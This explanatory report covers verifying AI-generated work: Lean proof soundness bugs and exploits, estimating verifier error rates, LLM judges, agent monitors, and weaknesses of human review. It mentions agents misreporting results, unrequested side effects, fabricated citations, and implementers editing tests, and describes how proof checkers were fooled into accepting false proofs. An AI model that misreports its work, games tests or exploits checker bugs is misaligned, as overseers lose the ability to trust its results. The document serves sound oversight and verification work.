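If the implementer notices a bad test first, it should report the conflict to the program's owner instead of editing the test.

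### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do for a date function that accepts any text. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, people or models write a statement and its proof in a programming language. A fairly small program called the *kernel* checks each step. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses.

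A rejection shows much less, because a model may have a correct argument that it can't translate into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a famous geometry problem that an OpenAI model settled with an 18-page proof in ordinary language. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly to prove an established result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

#### Does the statement say what its author meant?

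Like the tools in Philipp's project, the kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses what people want. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an experiment in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements based on problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent settled nine statements, which came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously solved.

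Problem 741 asks about the "density" of a set, which can mean several things. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. For problem 138, it settled only a variant of the question. These proofs can all be valid, but it would be a mistake to count the nine accepted statements as nine solved problems.

The remedy is for an expert to read the statement and every definition it depends on, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark has 68 formal statements, 50 of them from an existing public collection. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, checked each one. Epoch AI still warns that there may be errors, because its team aren't Lean experts, and says it is looking for more reviewers.

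Proofs about software cover only the behaviour that someone specified. A 2026 post on kirancodes.me describes two bugs that affected lean-zip, a compression program with correctness proofs written in Lean. Both were in code that the proofs did not cover. One was in the code that reads archives, which used the size given in the file without checking it. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, where a specially made 156-byte file could cause a memory error.

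#### Which axioms does the proof use?

Lean has three standard axioms, which are enough for most mathematics, but a proof can add others. For example, the command `native_decide` settles a claim by compiling a program and running it. It adds an axiom that the program's result is right, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a proof checker can accept an invalid proof. The security company found a mismatch in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Given a request for one byte at an impossibly large position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results let the company derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits used this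 one to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean marked the proof as correct.

The supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was invalid, although the theorem is true. Lean's `#print axioms` command exposed the trick by listing an axiom from `native_decide` alongside the three standard ones. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

A pipeline can automate this check with Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers for proofs that may be dishonest. Adamczewski and Bloom use it on every submission:

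1. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles.
2. It compares the statement with a trusted copy. It also compares every definition that the statement depends on, so a submission can't redefine a term to make the claim trivial.
3. It rejects the proof if it uses any axiom beyond the standard three.
4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again, without relying on the submitter's own results.

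This still leaves the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox to trust.

#### Is the checker sound?

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an invalid proof. Lean's kernel failed this standard in July 2026. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture, an open problem, is that a simple rule for halving or enlarging numbers always leads to 1. The disproof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled some complex data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour.

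Lean's release notes (2026) confirm that the bug worked even against Comparator. Listing the axioms wouldn't have helped either, since VulnCheck's security notice *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) describes a proof of a contradiction, made possible by the bug, that uses no axioms. A less serious kernel bug, fixed a week earlier, worked only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's release notes say it didn't affect Comparator.

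A second checker can catch a faulty proof if it doesn't share the first checker's bug. Nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs, didn't have the bug that Kumar exploited. But it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. Lean's developers have since recommended using the latest version of nanoda to check proofs that might be malicious.

Trail of Bits suggests more work on alternatives such as lean4lean. However, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean's developers based it directly on the official kernel, so it probably shares some of the same bugs. The Lean Kernel Arena helps users compare checkers by running many of them on the same valid and invalid proofs.

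Epoch expects bugs in Lean to cause very few false acceptances, and thinks people will easily recognize those that occur. That is plausible for a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which many mathematicians would examine because it would be so surprising. A false proof that an invoicing program handles dates correctly would get much less attention, because everyone involved would expect the proof to pass.

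## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

A team can find out how often its verifier is wrong by having people check a sample of its verdicts:

1. Save every result with its verdict, along with the implementer, the verifier, the prompt and the type of task.
2. Pick results at random from the accepted work and, separately, from the rejected work.
3. Have someone decide whether each result is correct without seeing the verdict.
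4. Estimate *s* and *f* from these labels, with an interval for each.
5. Repeat the measurement when a model, a prompt or the type of task changes.

### Labelling a sample

Suppose a verifier has judged 2,000 changes to the invoicing program and similar software. It accepted 1,600 and rejected 400. The team labels 200 of the acceptances and 100 of the rejections:

| Verdict | All changes | Labelled | Correct in the sample | Wrong in the sample | Correct, scaled up | Wrong, scaled up |
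|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,600 | 200 | 173 | 27 | 1,384 | 216 |
| Rejected | 400 | 100 | 18 | 82 | 72 | 328 |

Each labelled acceptance stands for eight changes and each labelled rejection for four, so the team has to scale up the counts before calculating the rates. That gives *s* = 1,384/1,456, or 0.95, and *f* = 216/544, or 0.40. Without the scaling, *f* would be 27/109, or 0.25, because the team labelled a larger fraction of the rejected changes than of the accepted ones.

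A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of 0.93 to 0.97 for *s* and 0.31 to 0.49 for *f*. The interval for *f* is wide because it depends mostly on the 27 wrong changes the team found among the acceptances.

Checking only rejected work misses the wrong changes that the verifier accepted. A team might do this because people are more likely to dispute a rejection than a pass. In this example, the team would find that 18 of 100 rejections were mistakes and might make the verifier more lenient. The verifier would then probably accept even more wrong changes, but the team would see only that disputes were falling.

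Checking only the accepted work is better, because it shows that 13.5% of that work is wrong. But it doesn't give *s* or *f*, both of which the team needs to interpret later batches where a different share of the work is correct.

#### Why the labels should be blind

People tend to move towards a verifier's verdict once they have seen it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this with recordings of an AI agent doing tasks on websites. Annotators labelled each run as a success or failure on their own, then saw an AI verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their label. They changed 34 labels, about one in six, and 33 of the new labels matched the verifier's verdict. The verifier had accepted 38% of the runs that annotators first labelled successful, but 65% of those they labelled successful after seeing its verdicts,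 although the verdicts themselves were the same.

Some of the changes corrected real mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right search filters, and an annotator was inclined to pass it, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the results. A team can get this benefit and still measure the verifier fairly if annotators save a label before they see the verdict. The team can then report the rates under both the original and revised labels.

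Annotators also need a written standard. On 22 of 106 tasks, the annotators disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded, even before they saw any verdicts. An expert on Rosset's team also reviewed 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them failures under the team's own rules. Human labels, like tests, can be wrong, so a surprising disagreement with the verifier is a reason to recheck the evidence.

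### Seeded faults

Random sampling is inefficient when wrong acceptances are rare. If 95% of changes are correct, and *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10, then about one accepted change in 180 is wrong. Labelling 200 accepted changes would probably find one or two wrong ones, which is far too few to estimate *f*.

The team can instead put known errors into copies of correct work and count how many the verifier misses. These *seeded faults* need no later labelling, although someone should confirm that each one breaks a criterion. The team should also mix in unaltered copies, because a verifier that rejects everything would catch every fault.

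Suppose the verifier catches all 60 seeded faults. Its miss rate isn't necessarily zero. If it misses a share *m* of such faults, the chance that it catches 60 in a row is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the verifier catches all 60 faults, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of faults approximates this bound. To bring the bound below 1%, the verifier would have to catch 299 faults without a miss. If it misses 3 of 60, the upper bound is about 12%.

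This calculation covers only faults like the ones the team planted, and those may be easier to find than natural ones. An obvious fault to plant in the date function is swapping the day and the month, which the first criterion would expose. A real implementer might treat every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function would then accept 29/02/2100, a date that doesn't exist, and still meet all five criteria.

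A verifier that catches every crude planted fault may still miss many of a strong implementer's own mistakes, which tend to be more convincing. More realistic faults to plant include ones that got past the verifier before and wrong changes that the current implementer made. The planted faults should also vary, because 60 versions of the same swapped date amount to little more than one test.

Seeded faults work best alongside a labelled sample. If the verifier misses many seeded faults, the team knows there is a problem, but even if it catches them all, the team still needs to check the accepted changes for natural faults.

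### Estimating how much work is correct

Once the team knows *s* and *f*, it can estimate the quality of a new batch from the verdicts alone. Let *q* be the share of results that the verifier accepts. As in the cost calculation, this is:

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *q* = *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*), and therefore:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of the next 2,000 changes, with *s* still at 0.95 and *f* at 0.40. Then *p* is 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. The share of accepted work that is wrong is (1 − *p*)*f*/*q*, or about 14%.

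If the acceptance rate drops 10 points to 70% in a later batch, the share of work that is correct, *p*, falls 18 points to about 55%, and the share of accepted work that is wrong rises to 26%.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows that the raw acceptance rate can be too high or too low. The acceptance rate equals *p*, the true share of correct work, only when *p* is *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*), which is 0.89 for this verifier. It overstates *p* when *p* is below that value and understates it when *p* is above.

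#### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate of *p* is only as good as the estimates of *s* and *f*. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance, where *n* is the number of new verdicts, *m*₀ is the number of wrong results in the labelled set and *m*₁ is the number of correct ones:

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

The first term comes from the new batch and the other two from the labels. Suppose the team estimated *s* and *f* from 100 correct and 100 wrong results, then collected 2,000 new verdicts. The labels would account for about 84% of the variance, so running the verifier on more changes would hardly reduce it. The 95% interval for *p*, with Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, runs from about 65% to 82%. An interval that assumed every verdict was correct would run from 78% to 82% and exclude the best estimate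 of 73%.

The share of accepted work that is wrong is also uncertain. With *s* fixed at 0.95, moving *f* from the low end of the earlier interval (0.31) to the high end (0.49) raises that share from 9% to 20%.

A team that has to pay for 200 labels anyway could label 200 randomly chosen changes from the new batch and ignore the verifier. That would give an interval of about 6 points on either side of the estimate, narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

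The correction is therefore most useful when the team can use the same labels for many batches. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the share of correct work changes, as long as the verifier treats correct and wrong results as it did before. The 13.5% from the labelled acceptances wouldn't apply to a batch with a different share of correct work, because it depends on how much of the first batch was correct.

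### When the old rates no longer apply

This assumption can fail when the implementer changes. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of weak and strong implementers, that *f* is 0.32 for a weak model and 0.83 for a strong one that is right 90% of the time. A team measures *f* with the weak model, then switches to the strong one. If the verifier accepts all the correct work, it will accept 98.3% of the strong model's results. If the team puts the old *f* into the formula, it will estimate that 97.5% of the work is correct and that 0.8% of the accepted work is wrong, when the true figures are 90% and 8.4%.

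Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this problem can make the worse of two models look better. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as one of the judges. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
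| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with the same *s* and *f* for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate rates for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, correcting with shared rates made the error much worse, and the 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, far from the true value. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones; *s* and *f* differed by only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate rates removed most of the false difference but widened the interval to between −64 and +53.

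The instability comes from dividing by the gap, *s* − *f*. When *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.40, an error of one point in the acceptance rate moves *p* by 1.8 points. When the gap is 0.09, the same error moves *p* by 11 points. Fiedler recommends reporting *s*, *f* and the gap alongside any corrected score, each with an interval, and making a weaker claim if the gap is small or differs between models. Even with these precautions, a corrected comparison can be wrong. In mathematics, the two models had nearly equal gaps, but the shared correction still produced a difference between the models where there was almost none.

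PPI++, the last method in the table, starts with the share of correct results in the labelled sample. It adjusts this figure by part of the difference between the verifier's acceptance rates on the new work and on the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the verifier is worse, so a useless verifier does little harm to the estimate. PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, though it overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

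Lee and colleagues are less favourable to these methods because they found that the original version becomes biased when the share of correct work differs between the sample and the new batch. The two studies concern different changes. The correction with *s* and *f* may be better when the same implementer starts to receive harder tasks, provided the verifier's error rates stay the same. The team needs new labels for a new implementer, whichever method it uses.

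Replacing the verifier or its prompt takes less work, because the team can test the new version on results it has already labelled. Those labels don't depend on the verifier's decisions. If the team uses those results to improve the prompt, however, it needs a fresh set of labelled results to measure the final version.

### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues' verifier, which they call the Universal Verifier, checks agents that use a computer by clicking and typing. Its input is the task, a log of the agent's actions and a screenshot from each step. It works like this:

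1. A model writes the criteria from the task alone, without seeing what the agent did.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
3. It extracts evidence from those screenshots.
4. It scores each criterion first from the agent's own account and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal a false claim.
5. It looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
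6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

In an early version, a single model call wrote the criteria and scored them. It tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had already done, so the researchers separated the two jobs. The second scoring step is useful for catching small errors. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, while the page on the screen showed 2.8%.

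The researchers compared the verifier with two earlier ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Their own experts labelled the first set of 140 runs. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the second set of 106. Rosset and colleagues report error rates for each verifier, which convert to these values:

| Verifier | Model | *s*, first set | *f*, first set | *s*, second set | *f*, second set |
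|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

Giving the older verifiers a stronger model made them accept far fewer failed runs, but also fewer successful ones. The Universal Verifier still outperformed them when they used the same model, which suggests that its design matters. Its false accept rate is low, but it rejects almost a third of successful runs. It also needs many model calls, 65 in one typical run with 47 screenshots.

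The false accept rate of 1% is probably too optimistic. The researchers developed the verifier on the first set, running 32 experiments over three weeks. The reported rates also imply that the set contained only about 59 failed runs. Even if the verifier had accepted none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, for the same reason as with the 60 seeded faults.

The second set is a better test, although it is also small. Its rates imply about 17 successful runs and 89 failed ones, so the verifier accepted roughly 12 successes and 7 failures. The false accept rate was only 8%, but more than a third of the acceptances were wrong because so few runs had succeeded. There are also fewer successes than the annotators' first labels would suggest, so these rates probably use the labels they gave after seeing the verdicts.

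Both sets contain runs by the same small agent, and a stronger agent's failures might be harder to detect. When the verifier was run repeatedly with identical prompts, its agreement with the experts ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, so a small improvement after a change of prompt may be due to chance.

### The Ramanujan Challenge

Between July and August 2026, a group of mathematicians invited anyone to prove ten formulas in number theory, with or without AI. One expresses 6/(3 − π) as an infinite continued fraction. A computer can check such a formula to many decimal places, but that doesn't prove it. A grader therefore has to notice when a program only confirms the digits or proves only part of the claim.

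Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* that they received 228 submissions and analysed 137 answers to the eight problems whose proofs they already knew. All 137 included a written proof, and 120 also included code. Human experts graded each proof and each set of code as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

The researchers then had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna grade the same work, first on their own and then with a pipeline. The pipeline ran the code and recorded what happened. It summarized the proof and the code independently of each other and listed where the two conflicted. The model then gave its grades. Both versions had the same cost limit, so higher spending doesn't explain the pipeline's better results.

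| Measure | Code alone | Code with pipeline | Proofs alone | Proofs with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same grade as the human | 54.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Wrongly graded as correct, share of all verdicts | 23.6% | 11.7% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| The same errors, as a share of verdicts on faulty work (*f*) | 30% | 15% | 12% | 8% |

Sorani and colleagues call the second row "false positives". It divides the errors by a total that includes verdicts on correct work, so its figures aren't false accept rates. The last row divides the same errors by the number of verdicts on work that the humans had graded partial or seriously flawed, which gives *f*.

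The pipeline halved *f* for code, mostly by removing errors in which a model had called partial work correct. Agreement without the pipeline was poor at 54.2%, the same rate that grading every submission's code as partial would have produced.

For written proofs, the pipeline lowered agreement with the humans. It made all three models stricter, and the share of correct proofs they failed to recognize rose from 28.4% to 35.8%. But a "correct" grade became more trustworthy. The models' counts imply that the share of proofs graded "correct" that were actually correct rose from 80% without the pipeline to 84% with it. A team that worries most about wrong acceptances might therefore prefer the pipeline despite its lower overall agreement.

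The human grades have two weaknesses as ground truth. Only one person graded each part of a submission, and the graders of the written proofs and ordinary code had read AI summaries listing possible faults. The pipeline gave the models similar summaries, so some of the improvement on code could come from humans and models relying on similar lists. This is less of a concern for Lean code, because the Lean expert didn't use the summaries. The researchers didn't test the pipeline's parts separately, so it isn't clear whether running the code or comparing the summaries helped more.

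### E-valuator

Some verifiers score an agent after every step so a pipeline can stop a failing run early. But each additional check also increases the chance of stopping a good run by mistake. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a good run and the checks are independent, ten checks will stop about 40% of good runs.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, present a method that limits this error over the whole run, however many steps it takes. It works with any verifier that gives scores:

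1. The team collects finished runs with the verifier's scores, labels each as a success or a failure, and splits them into two groups.
2. From the first group, a simple statistical model learns how much more likely a given sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. This ratio is the evidence against a run.
3. For each successful run in the second group, the method records the highest ratio that the run reached at any step.
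4. It sets a threshold high enough that few successful runs should ever cross it.
5. During a new run, it updates the ratio after every step and raises an alarm if the ratio crosses the threshold.

The third step deals with the repeated checks. If a run's highest ratio stays below the threshold, none of its checks can raise an alarm.

The team chooses *α*, the largest share of successful runs it is willing to stop by mistake, and *δ*, the risk it accepts that an unlucky set of labelled runs leads to a threshold that breaks this limit. The second group needs at least log *δ* / log(1 − *α*) successful runs, or the method never raises an alarm. If *α* and *δ* are both 5%, that is 59 runs, by the same calculation as for seeded faults.

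The guarantee assumes that new successful runs are independent of each other and come from the same population as the labelled ones, so a different agent, verifier or mix of tasks can invalidate it. A poor estimate of the ratio makes the method worse at catching failures, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded, so the method limits 1 − *s* but not *f*, the share of failing runs that get through. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee while letting every failure pass.

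How many failures the method catches therefore has to be measured. Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on six sets of mathematics and general questions. On HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from several documents, they allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs. The method stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones, so *f* was 0.22 and *s* was 0.69. Applying a fixed cutoff to the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failures but stopped 60% of successes. Using the new threshold without the ratio caught 36% of failures and stopped 12% of successes.

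Stopping runs early also saves money, but the agent gets fewer answers right. On the MATH benchmark, it used 84% of its original tokens and its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

If missed failures matter more, as with the invoice dates, a team can limit those instead by swapping the two roles, as Sadhuka and colleagues point out. The team would then set the threshold from failed runs and need at least 59 of them for the same 5% limits, but would have no guaranteed limit on how many good fixes the pipeline stopped.

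## When people must recheck the verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 changes a week, and a person spends 15 minutes rechecking each one. That takes 250 hours a week, or more than six full-time jobs. If 5% of the accepted changes are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of those, they find 30 wrong changes and let 20 through. They work more than eight hours for each wrong change they find, because 19 of every 20 changes they read are fine.

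If AI then doubles the number of changes and the team hires nobody, the reviewers have seven and a half minutes for each one.

### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that become part of the code) per engineer.

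The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of the developers' AI use. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output per developer about 1.5 times by April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, partly because output rose across the whole organization, which the researchers couldn't credit to AI alone.

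The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
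| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares and the growth in volume together suggest that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests in total as before. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

Careful review also stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human reviews that included comments took more than 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review.

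He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers weren't disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. Neither measure counts bugs that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. The figures on review are simple trends from one company, and a reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code carefully.

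Human review is even rarer in a larger collection of pull requests by AI agents. Of the 33,596 pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had some human participation.

### How rechecking goes wrong

A reviewer who has approved 50 good changes in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that checking every item turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. This happens easily when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% of cases contained made-up information. At that rate, a doctor who checks ten summaries a day would see one such case about every seven working days, while a hospital that produces 1,000 a week would have about 15 a week.

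Reviewers show signs of approving work out of habit when they spend too little time on it to have read it, or when they almost stop rejecting it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking review times, rejection rates and the reasons for rejections. It also warns against treating a high correction rate as proof of good oversight or a low one as proof of bad oversight, since a low rate may mean that the work is correct.

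Reviewers can also *anchor* on the verdict, meaning they start from it and don't move far enough away. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Annotators who revised their labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdicts mostly moved towards those verdicts.

An AI review may draw people's attention to the less important problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received reviews written by a language model found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

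*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey about AI-written reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, in which only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. But people may not notice that they have anchored on the AI's judgment, so an experiment is better evidence. A team could hide the verifier's verdict from reviewers on a random half of its changes. If reviewers agree with the verifier much more often when they can see its verdict, the verdict is influencing them, which could make their reviews better or worse.

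Another shortcut is to read the verifier's summary instead of the work itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with serious effects when the display listed the agent's steps with summaries between them. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because an omission can reverse its meaning.

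*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that developers using its proposed system may accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions of their changes without checking them, though it doesn't measure whether they do. One way to detect the problem is to ask reviewers something that the summary doesn't cover. For example, a reviewer who has read only the summary "date validation fixed" won't know what the function does with 31/02/2026.

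If people repeat the whole check, the verifier saves them no time. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes this problem for public defenders, who may have footage of one incident from a dozen cameras. If an AI searches the footage for evidence, a lawyer who wants to be sure that it missed nothing still has to watch for hours. A team can spot this problem by timing reviews with and without the verifier.

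Over time, reviewers may lose the knowledge they need to judge the work. Austin Brown, an engineer at A Place for Mom, calls this "comprehension debt" in an AAIF article that promotes a conference on AI agents. He says an engineer can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, without understanding it well enough to fix it in the middle of the night. This is a practitioner's opinion, though He et al. cite research that links AI tools to weaker understanding of code. They also cite an experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. A team has this problem if nobody can explain a failure without asking a model.

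Finally, several people can approve something that none of them has checked. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court case in which a lawyer filed a document citing nonexistent cases. The trial court relied on those cases in its order, which an appeal court later vacated. In a coding pipeline, the person who requested a change may trust the reviewer to check it, while the reviewer trusts the verifier.

The roles of author and reviewer can also blur. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 28% of human review comments gave instructions to an agent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of steering from an independent review. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they valued a clear statement of who owns an AI-written change, but the survey didn't measure what they do in practice. The sign of blurred roles is a change that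 has several approvals but nobody who can explain why it's correct.

### Experts check an AI's answers to Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's work on open mathematics problems shows how much work people may still have to do after an AI verifier approves an answer. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave 700 conjectures listed as open on Bloom's website of Erdős problems to Aletheia, a system based on Google's Gemini models.

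Aletheia runs a repair loop between a generator, a verifier and a reviser. All three work in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker.

The verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians then graded them in stages, and their grades for 200 of the answers were:

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but beside the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |

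More than two thirds of the answers the verifier passed were wrong, and only about one in 15 was useful. Better checking of the proofs could have removed many of the 137 wrong answers, but not the 50 that were correct but answered questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask.

A stronger version of problem 75 shows how this can happen. The problem is whether a certain kind of infinite graph (a set of points with lines between them) exists. The website's wording left out a condition on the number of points, and Aletheia answered the question as written. The mathematicians also found that its answer cited a result that doesn't exist and contained an invalid step, which they repaired by adding an assumption. A 1982 paper already contained essentially the same answer as the repaired version.

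Even when an answer was correct and addressed the right question, people had to search the literature to see whether it was new, which was slow. The study's abstract lists seemingly new solutions to five of the 13 problems and earlier solutions found for the other eight. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) count only four new solutions. They exclude a problem that turned out to be nearly identical to one from a 2012 Chinese high-school exam. The researchers also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces a published idea without citing it.

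The experts graded about 15 answers for each meaningful one and 50 for each of the four new solutions. If grading an answer took two hours (an invented figure), each new solution would have taken 100 hours of grading before the literature search. The verifier still saved a lot of work, because without it the experts would have had to read 700 answers, one per conjecture.

Aletheia did much better on easier problems. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. The two tests used slightly different versions of the system, but the gap is probably due mainly to the low base rate on open problems.

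Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions for greater accuracy, because expert time is limited. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* gives more weight to the risk that a strict verifier might discard an important discovery. Its verifier helped resolve three open conjectures, and experts have confirmed the proofs. A strict verifier is easier to justify for routine software changes, where discarding a correct result usually means only making another attempt.

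### How to divide the reviewers' time

Suppose the team with 1,000 accepted changes a week can afford 50 hours of review, enough to read 200 changes. It has a rule that picks out the riskiest 200, for example those that affect payments or shared code. These contain 30 of the 50 wrong changes, spread evenly, and reviewers still catch 60% of the wrong ones they read:

| Plan | Hours | Wrong changes caught | Wrong changes left | Hours per catch |
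|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 250 | 30 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Read 200 at random | 50 | 6 | 44 | 8.3 |
| Read the riskiest 200 | 50 | 18 | 32 | 2.8 |
| Read 160 of the riskiest and 40 of the other changes at random | 50 | 15 | 35 | 3.3 |

Reading only the riskiest changes catches the most errors per hour, but the team learns nothing about the other 800. If the rule stops working, perhaps because the implementer starts making a new kind of mistake, nobody will notice. The mixed plan catches about three fewer wrong changes a week but gives the team a running estimate of how many the rule misses. A sample of 40 is small, so the team should combine several weeks of results before drawing conclusions.

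The verifier can also help choose what people review, and systems with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in how well they do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. With 1,000 changes a week and 15 minutes per review, the difference is 24 hours of work a week.

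**Judging before seeing the verifier's verdict** keeps reviewers from anchoring on it, but takes as long as reviewing without a verifier. It therefore suits the random sample, where the team also needs independent labels to measure error rates. For other cases, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking reviewers to explain their agreements with the AI as well as their disagreements, and auditing some of the agreements.

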